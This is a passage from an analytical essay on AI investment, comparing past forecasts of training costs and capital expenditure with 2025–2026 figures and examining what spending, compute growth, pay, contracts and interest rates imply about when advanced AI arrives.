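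Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good comparison for 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training cost in two ways, from the rental price of the chips and from the chips' loss of value during the run plus the electricity. Both gave $490 million. Cotra's figure, about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices, was roughly two and a half times as high. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates in *The price of the frontier* shows that the record training cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate, which would make Cotra's forecast about two years early.

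Her forecast may have been closer than that, because it included training runs that companies never announce. A secret run costing two and a half times as much as Grok 4's would have made her right.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that Cotra's forecast of how fast companies' willingness to spend would grow was close. She assumed that the cost of a single training run would quadruple each year until 2025 and then grow by about 40% a year. Poleg's chart shows the cost rising about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubling each year, which is slower than her first rate and faster than her second.

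Comparing Cotra's $1 billion forecast with the wrong total would reverse the conclusion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for all the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Cotra's forecast looks much too low when compared with the $5 billion, and about 400 times too low when compared with the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025.

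### A panel that expected $35 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, answered. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and by July 2023 the institute had concluded that this was already too low. Their median forecasts implied that the cost would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050, but the compute for Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025.

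Most of the lower forecasts took costs at the time and multiplied them by a modest factor. The forecasters had good reason to be cautious, since training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and developers appeared to be running short of text to train on. One team noted that if an earlier, much faster trend had continued, a single experiment would have cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. The team was right that this trend couldn't last, but costs could still grow quickly at a much slower rate.

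Even Cotra wavered that year. After a fall in technology shares, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

### Aschenbrenner's doubling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast of total world investment in AI in June 2024. It appears as a table in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated AI investment in 2024 at $100–200 billion, based on Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips, which were approaching $100 billion a year, and the growth in large technology companies' capital expenditure. He then assumed that the total would double every year.

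Goldman Sachs published a baseline in 2026 that covers similar things, namely compute, data centres and power:

| Year | Aschenbrenner | Goldman Sachs baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $500 billion | $765 billion |
| 2027 | possibly over $1 trillion | $1,011 billion |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | $1,220 billion |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | $1,579 billion |

His figure for 2026 was about 35% below this baseline and half of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs estimated in August with its broader method. The forecast was too low on either measure, though many readers had considered it extravagant.

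Aschenbrenner's growth rate was more accurate than his starting figure. Goldman Sachs puts total AI investment since 2022 at about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Subtracting the $1 trillion for 2026 leaves $800 billion for the three years before. Steady growth of a little over 110% a year would produce both figures, which is close to the annual doubling he forecast. It would also put 2024 investment at about $220 billion, compared with his figure of $150 billion.

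AMD's forecast was also too low, even though a chip maker has good reason to be optimistic. Aschenbrenner cites its forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. Goldman Sachs' baseline puts spending on compute at $494 billion in 2026, although that may include equipment AMD didn't count.

Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026, and that this would persuade companies to invest far more. Of the several leading model developers whose revenue is listed in Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, Anthropic has the highest, at $47 billion a year in May 2026, while Google's Gemini has about $15 billion. Companies invested more than he expected even though AI revenue was lower, which left the boom more dependent on expectations of future sales.

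His essay has a separate table for the largest single cluster of chips, which he expected to cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. Worldwide spending can't be used to check that forecast.

### Why analysts lag

Wall Street analysts constantly revise their forecasts of listed companies' capital expenditure. In August 2026 the financial magazine Barron's, in an article republished by Mint, reported that the average estimates for the 2027 financial year had risen by an average of 183% across five hyperscalers, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's estimate had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, Oracle's by 262%, Meta's by 162%, Amazon's by 147% and Microsoft's by 78%.

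Revisions to the 2027 forecasts can't be counted as errors until the year is over and the companies' spending is known. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 are closer to a fair test. Before February, analysts expected Alphabet to spend less than $120 billion, at least 40% below the roughly $200 billion the company now expects to spend. Other forecasts were also too low. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) reports that sales of AI infrastructure reached $337 billion in 2025.

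Analysts lag mainly because they rely on company guidance. Companies usually give figures for the current year and only hints about the next, so analysts assume moderate growth. Managers also have a reason to keep their guidance low. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its guidance range from $190 billion to $205 billion in July. Following guidance is also safer for an analyst's reputation, because if the forecast is wrong, other analysts will have made the same mistake.

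Suppose an analyst always expects next year's spending to be 20% above this year's. Spending actually grows by 70% a year for two years and then falls by 30%:

| Year | Actual spending | Forecast a year earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 170 | 120 | 29% too low |
| 3 | 289 | 204 | 29% too low |
| 4 | 202 | 347 | 71% too high |

The analyst used the same rule in year 4 as in earlier years. Its forecasts were too low during the boom and far too high at the end of it.

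Real guidance could be even slower to fall, because it would include spending that companies had already committed to under long contracts.

Goldman Sachs tries to avoid the problem by watching figures that should move before capital expenditure does, such as Taiwan's and South Korea's imports of chip-making equipment, purchases of memory and the price of renting AI chips. In August all of its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022, which supports a forecast of strong near-term growth. But that period contains one long boom and no serious slump, so it can't be used to judge how early the indicators would signal a slump.

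### What could hold spending back in 2027

Barron's found that analysts expected the major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs' baseline forecast for the whole world is almost the same. But Goldman Sachs explains that its baseline uses Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's revenue, so it may lag behind actual spending as the analysts' forecasts do. The bank's August forecast has AI investment rising from 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.3%, or about $1.5 trillion, in 2027.

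Whether the hyperscalers spend nearer $1.1 trillion or $1.3 trillion in 2027 matters a great deal to their lenders. If their operating cash flow in 2026 equals their capital expenditure of $777 billion, and then grows by 23%, its average annual rate since 2023, they would have $956 billion to invest in 2027. To spend $1.1 trillion, they would need $144 billion of outside money, even before paying any dividends. To spend $1.3 trillion, which is only 18% more, they would need $344 billion, more than twice as much outside money.

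Investors might well supply the money, since Alphabet alone raised $41 billion from bonds and shares in the third quarter of 2026. However, the funding is less diverse than it looks. Catalyst notes that hyperscalers and chip makers have guaranteed some of the private finance for other companies' data centres. Doubts about one large company could therefore make it harder for several others to borrow.

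Power costs much less than chips, but a shortage can hold up a whole data centre. It accounts for only $50 billion of Goldman Sachs' $1,011 billion for 2027. Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the tightest limit on supply, since American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He estimated that gas-fired plants for 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production, would cost about $100 billion and could be built in about two years. He thought the real obstacles were permits, regulation and companies' climate commitments. This makes it hard to forecast power supply from spending plans, because money alone doesn't speed up permits.

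Chip production is slower to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, had taken about five years to double in size. Aschenbrenner expected AI to need about a quarter of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2026 and all of it in 2028. He thought memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips to their memory, would run short sooner.

A memory shortage in 2026 raised prices, which helped push up Meta's spending guidance. If prices rise by 20% in 2027, $1.3 trillion will buy only as much equipment as $1.08 trillion would have bought at 2026 prices. A forecaster who correctly predicted spending of $1.3 trillion could therefore still be badly wrong about the number of chips.

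### When would spending reach a tenth of US output?

Goldman Sachs' figures imply US output of about $32 trillion in 2026, so the hyperscalers' $777 billion is equivalent to 2.4% of it. If capital expenditure grows by a fraction g each year and output grows by 5% before inflation, the share after t years is

2.4% × ((1 + g) / 1.05)^t

Cash capital expenditure has grown by about 70% a year since 2023. These are the years in which spending would first pass three levels, at that rate and at two slower ones:

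| Growth in capital expenditure | 5% of US output | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 40% a year | 2029 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 20% a year | 2032 | 2037 | 2054 |

The 5% level is the top of Goldman Sachs's range for earlier technologies at their peak. The hyperscalers would pass it in two years at the recent rate. They also build and sell abroad, so world output is arguably a fairer basis for comparison, but using it would delay each date in the top row by only two or three years.

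No country can spend its whole output on data centres, so growth of 70% a year must end well before 2034, but the calculation can't show whether it will end in 2027 or 2031. Fortune (2024) reports a similar warning from Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the governance of compute, that by the mid-2030s the hardware for training a single model could in theory cost more than the entire US economy produces. He added that a model costing even 1% of output would have to be very capable.

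Individual laboratories can grow faster than total spending for a while by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a laboratory growing at that rate began with 5% of world spending, and the total grew by 87% a year, as hyperscalers' spending did in 2026, the laboratory would account for the entire total in just under four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concludes that laboratories can do this for a few years, but that further growth "would require an economic transformation".

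Forecasters who expect the boom to continue mostly assume a much slower rise. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US AI investment will reach 2.5% of output in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, however, estimates that the United States could spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of output a year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. Goldman Sachs puts investment in 2026 at only 1.8% of output, so if the two measures are comparable, spending would have to average more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2032 to match his estimate. That is possible by historical standards, but spending would have to stay near the peak level of earlier building booms for six years.

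### How much a run of low forecasts proves

Analysts' estimates for 2027 are probably still too low. Analysts have mostly revised their estimates upward, which suggests that they respond too slowly to new information. If they used it fully, the next revision would be about as likely to go down as up. Alphabet and Amazon have also said that they will spend more in 2027. Goldman Sachs' strategists call the consensus too conservative, but they may simply be extrapolating from the same upward revisions.

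The record is much weaker evidence about later years. Analysts were wrong about five companies at once, but those companies bought the same chips and served many of the same customers, so this was closer to one mistake than to five. The result also depends on when the forecasts are checked. The hyperscalers' spending fell by 3% in 2023, and anyone who checked at the end of that year would have thought the optimists careless.

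Aschenbrenner's successful forecast for 2026 is also poor support for his forecast of $8 trillion in 2030. His method of doubling works only while spending keeps doubling, and two good years can't show when that will stop. By his own estimates, that much investment would need as much electricity as the United States now produces and four times TSMC's advanced capacity. It would also equal about a fifth of US output in 2030 at ordinary growth rates. He accepts that such sums are plausible mainly if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, so using the $8 trillion as evidence that advanced AI is coming is largely circular.

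## What spending implies for when advanced AI arrives

Estimating when advanced AI will arrive requires more than a correct forecast of AI investment. One method is to calculate how much compute the money buys and how quickly that compute should improve AI models. The other is to infer from spending when executives and investors expect advanced AI, assuming they know more than outsiders. The first method produces specific dates, but they depend on a few very uncertain numbers. The second rarely produces a date, because most spending decisions make sense whether advanced AI is two years away or twenty.

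### From dollars to effective compute

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI development by Epoch AI, gives the price of a unit of effective compute as 1/(H × S). H is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware provides in a year, and S is the efficiency of the algorithms. The yearly growth of effective compute is therefore

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

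with each term expressed as a factor, so that 2 means doubling.

As an illustration, suppose that spending doubles every year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 a year. A ten-thousandfold gain takes

ln(10,000) / ln(8.4) = 4.3 years

If spending stays at its current level, the yearly factor falls to 4.2 and the same gain takes 6.4 years. "Spending" here means the yearly cost of the compute in use, such as rent. If a company buys its chips, a freeze would affect it more gradually, because each year's purchases add to the chips it already has.

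The hardware figures are fairly well known. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, though almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown by about 70% a year. Multiplying the two growth rates (1.7 × 1.49) gives a factor of about 2.5 a year, which matches the growth in the total computing power of newly sold chips reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Compute for training the leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of five a year, partly because laboratories use more chips at once and train for longer.

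Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The studies behind GATE imply that algorithms become 1.7 to 2.5 times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 4 or 5, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models it uses, with a range of uncertainty that reaches 10. The choice matters a great deal. With the other two factors as before, a ten-thousandfold gain would take:

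| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Spending doubles every year | Spending stays level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.9 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 5 times | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |

The slower the algorithmic progress, the more the date depends on money.

These figures cannot date the arrival of advanced AI, because nobody knows whether a ten-thousandfold gain would be too little, enough or far more than enough. Compute for training leading models has already grown by about that much since 2020. If the requirement is ten times higher than an analyst assumes, advanced AI arrives 1.1 years later than estimated when spending is doubling and 1.6 years later when it is level. Estimates of the requirement can easily differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and more data on capital expenditure would not settle that disagreement.

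### The wait for working machines

Money spent this year mostly buys computing power for later years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long companies have to wait as their plans get bigger:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
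| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Sites that use a gigawatt of power take about two years to build. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the building, installing the machines and connecting them takes another 150 days after the roof is on. A collapse in spending in January 2027 would therefore probably make little difference to laboratories' compute in the first half of that year.

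According to the essay on lead times, the delays should slow progress as well as postpone it. Returns on AI are so uncertain that investors should prefer to pay for one tenfold increase and see what it earns before paying for the next. If each step takes a year longer than the one before, growth slows. When Epoch AI published the essay in 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

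So far investors have been less patient than this. In 2026 the hyperscalers spent more than their businesses earned, well before most of the new capacity had produced any revenue. Some companies have also built much faster than usual, including xAI, which completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown wasn't visible in Epoch AI's November figures either, and Epoch's trends page describes the trends as likely to continue through 2030. However, a trend fitted to several years of data would be slow to reveal a recent change.

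### When less compute also means slower algorithms

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, but the calculation with level spending assumes that algorithmic progress happens by itself. Some improvements also save much more compute in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that limits on compute could therefore make such improvements harder to discover as well as less useful.

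Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a forecasting model. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that ideas may get harder to find. After a short adjustment,

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a factor of 4 counts as twice as much growth as a factor of 2.

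This makes the delay from a spending freeze much longer in the earlier illustration. Compute had been growing by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year. With level spending it grows by only 1.4, a third of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.4. The ten-thousandfold gain then takes 13 years instead of 6.4.

Whitfill and colleagues focused mainly on time horizons, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons.

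Whitfill and colleagues used spending plans that OpenAI had reportedly drawn up by September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They found that AI would become able to do one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

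The evidence for this model is decent but thin. Two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, come in several sizes that use the same algorithms, so differences within each family come mostly from compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the rise levelled off slightly at the highest levels. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

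The analysis also assumes that compute is the only constraint on research. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little, and halving the growth of compute would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But the assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve their own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. Anyone who expects that will think spending matters much less.

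### Spending in timeline models

Models that use investment to predict when advanced AI will arrive have become more elaborate since Cotra's 2020 forecast. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, written for Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI automates part of the economy and of AI research, which speeds up further progress. GATE has a similar loop, in which investment increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the larger economy can then fund more investment.

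GATE calculates how much a benevolent planner would invest to give people the highest consumption over time, rather than using investment figures from company accounts. Its designers chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition, so rivalry between companies doesn't affect the dates it produces. According to Epoch AI's essay on lead times, the model makes it optimal to invest $25 trillion immediately, a result the essay calls dubious. That is about 25 times what Goldman Sachs estimates the world will invest in AI in 2026. The gap could mean that investors are far too cautious, but GATE also leaves out many of the delays in building factories and data centres.

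In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This is a narrower threshold than advanced AI. They estimated the date from time horizons, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, so they guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring in and worked backwards from that figure.

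Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise when a company moves compute from research to customers or raises its prices. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and gives the most weight to the speed-up of engineers. The forecasters' individual median dates in August ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Their model also used compute growth, an input they hadn't updated since December 2025. Halstead said he now expected more capital expenditure than he had then.

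Three months later their forecasts moved sharply for a reason unrelated to investment. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive forecast from their August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

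All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work, a higher bar than the definition of advanced AI sets. In August, Lifland had given even odds that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by January 2030.

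The four largest technology companies barely changed their 2026 spending guidance between July and October. Capital expenditure alone therefore gave no reason to revise a timeline, although the forecasters had found what they considered the most important evidence of the year. That evidence comes from a single laboratory and rests partly on judgement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people were only catching up with what the laboratories had been reporting for months.

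If METR is right, compute is already not the only limit on research at Anthropic. Money still matters because running many AI systems as researchers requires chips. But the same budget would produce faster progress than before, so forecasts based on the past relationship between spending and capability would underestimate progress.

### What pay, contracts and defence budgets reveal

Executives at frontier laboratories know things that outsiders don't, so their decisions might reveal when they expect advanced AI. Some of Meta's 2025 offers to AI researchers covered four or six years. Meta may have been willing to pay very large sums for the right people because it thought the next few years would be decisive. But offering to pay researchers into the 2030s could instead suggest that Meta didn't expect AI to replace them soon.

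The total value of a pay package doesn't show how long a company expects a researcher to remain useful. A $200 million package could reflect a researcher worth $100 million a year whom AI will replace in two years, or one worth about $33 million a year who will be useful for six. The length of the contract is also a poor guide, because companies spread share awards over several years to discourage people from leaving, and someone who loses the job usually forfeits the shares they haven't yet received.

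Epoch AI expects top researchers to earn more as AI takes over research and their work shifts towards managing large numbers of AI agents, since one person's judgement would then affect far more work. It also warns against reading too much into pay gaps. If a researcher who earned 100 times as much were really 100 times better, AI that matched the best researchers would speed up progress much more than AI that matched average ones. That difference would be far smaller if most of the pay gap came from the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay.

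Long compute contracts are consistent with an even wider range of arrival dates for advanced AI. Some of Anthropic's run to 2036. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, Anthropic will want as many chips as possible to run it, and if it arrives in 2045, customers will still be using ordinary models in the meantime. The contracts are a mistake only if demand falls. Suppliers make a similar bet over a longer period. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that new factories for turbines, transformers and other equipment pay off only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. A turbine maker that refuses to expand may doubt that the boom will last without having any opinion about advanced AI.

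A company's willingness to pay more to get chips sooner would be better evidence of when it expects advanced AI than the length of its contracts. If chips improve by 49% per dollar each year, a company that spends $10 billion on them now could buy the same performance for $6.7 billion by waiting a year. It must think that having the chips for that year is worth at least $3.3 billion. But ordinary sales can easily justify that, as Anthropic's revenue from serving customers shows. If a laboratory paid heavily for early delivery of chips it meant to use only for research, that would be stronger evidence that it expected a breakthrough soon.

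Defence budgets are the least useful of the three indicators for judging when advanced AI will arrive, because they mostly pay for more immediate military needs. The Pentagon also wants submarines and a new battleship, which would serve for decades. Its planners probably did not consult a forecast of advanced AI, because shipyards, members of Congress and the Chinese navy were more pressing concerns. The plans are therefore weak evidence that the government expects naval warfare in the 2050s to look much as it does now.

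### Do interest rates show what markets expect?

Interest rates have an advantage over all these signals because they cover specific periods. A bond that matures in 30 years reflects expectations about the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Since rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, either the technology was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

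In the standard economic model, the short-term real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With 1% impatience, a γ of 1, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If advanced AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would be 31%.

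The effect on long-term bonds is much weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose that advanced AI either starts growth of 30% a year in ten years' time or doesn't arrive within 30 years. In the same model, a 30-year bond would yield:

| Chance of fast growth from year 10 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

With fast growth, people would be almost 500 times richer by the time the bond matured and would hardly care about its payout. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for its worth if growth stays normal, so a 10% chance of fast growth raises its yield by only about a third of a percentage point. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would also give a yield of 5.3%. On these assumptions, low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident advanced AI will arrive soon, but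 investors could still take the possibility seriously.

Bond prices have moved in the opposite direction to this theory's prediction around the release of new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, according to a crowdsourced forecast.

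An earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, said investors might have become less worried about extreme outcomes, whether extinction or enormous wealth. Andrews and Farboodi also considered lower expected growth. Neither change would be a natural response to news that AI is improving faster than people thought, so the newer result makes the falls harder to explain with the standard theory. Thirty events is also a small sample, even with statistical tests designed for small samples.

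Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also examined open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, so the combined effect of all releases may be small. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to have different economic effects, for example on who gets the profits. This result is not a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

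Some economists think advanced AI could lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who drops the assumption that everyone shares equally in growth. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe loans falls close to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A worker who might lose a job to AI would want to save more, however fast the overall economy grew.

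Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives a very different answer. Households compete to build up wealth before advanced AI arrives because that wealth may determine how much AI labour they control, and interest rates settle at about 35% afterwards. The model assumes growth of 30%, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but assumptions about who benefits clearly matter a lot. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects new treatments that add decades of healthy life, for instance, might save for them instead of borrowing.

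Heavy AI spending also makes it harder to treat rising interest rates as a sign that advanced AI is near. Technology companies now borrow tens of billions of dollars for data centres, which can itself push up rates. If rates rise in 2027, bond investors may only be charging more because Alphabet and Meta want to borrow so much, though some people will claim that investors have recognised that advanced AI is near.

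### Rivalry can bring the date forward or push it back

The most direct effect of rivalry is that companies spend more and put a larger share of their compute into research. In Gan's model, laboratories that race finish the final stage of development in 18 months instead of 69. Competition can also waste effort. If three equally large laboratories keep their chips separate, each has a third of the compute that a joint project would have. At the illustrative growth of 8.4 times a year, effective compute triples in about six months, so the division would delay the largest training run by roughly that long.

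Secrecy adds to the waste because laboratories unknowingly repeat one another's experiments. But a single project might choose the wrong approach and have no rival to prove it wrong. In Loury's model, the discovery comes sooner when more companies compete, even though they duplicate one another's work. Duplication alone is therefore unlikely to make advanced AI arrive later than it would without a race, unless competition also raises chip prices so much that the extra money buys little.

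A financial collapse is a more plausible way for rivalry to delay advanced AI. Companies afraid of falling behind may borrow more than they can repay, and lenders may then refuse to finance even sensible projects. If spending in the illustration doubles each year for two years, halves in the third, and then stays level, the ten-thousandfold gain takes 5.9 years. That is 1.6 years longer than if the boom had continued, but about six months less than if spending had never grown.

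The halving probably overstates the effect on compute. Chips keep working after their owner goes bankrupt, and a surviving laboratory could rent them cheaply, so compute would fall much less than new investment. But the illustration probably understates the effect on algorithmic progress, which it leaves unchanged. A laboratory that lost its funding might have to cancel experiments and dismiss researchers, and investors who had lost money once might stay away for years.

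How much spending affects when advanced AI arrives depends on how near it is. If Lifland and colleagues are right about it arriving in 2027, companies have already ordered or installed most of the necessary compute, and neither fiercer competition nor a crash would change the date much. If advanced AI requires another decade of growth, most of the spending that will determine the date hasn't happened yet.
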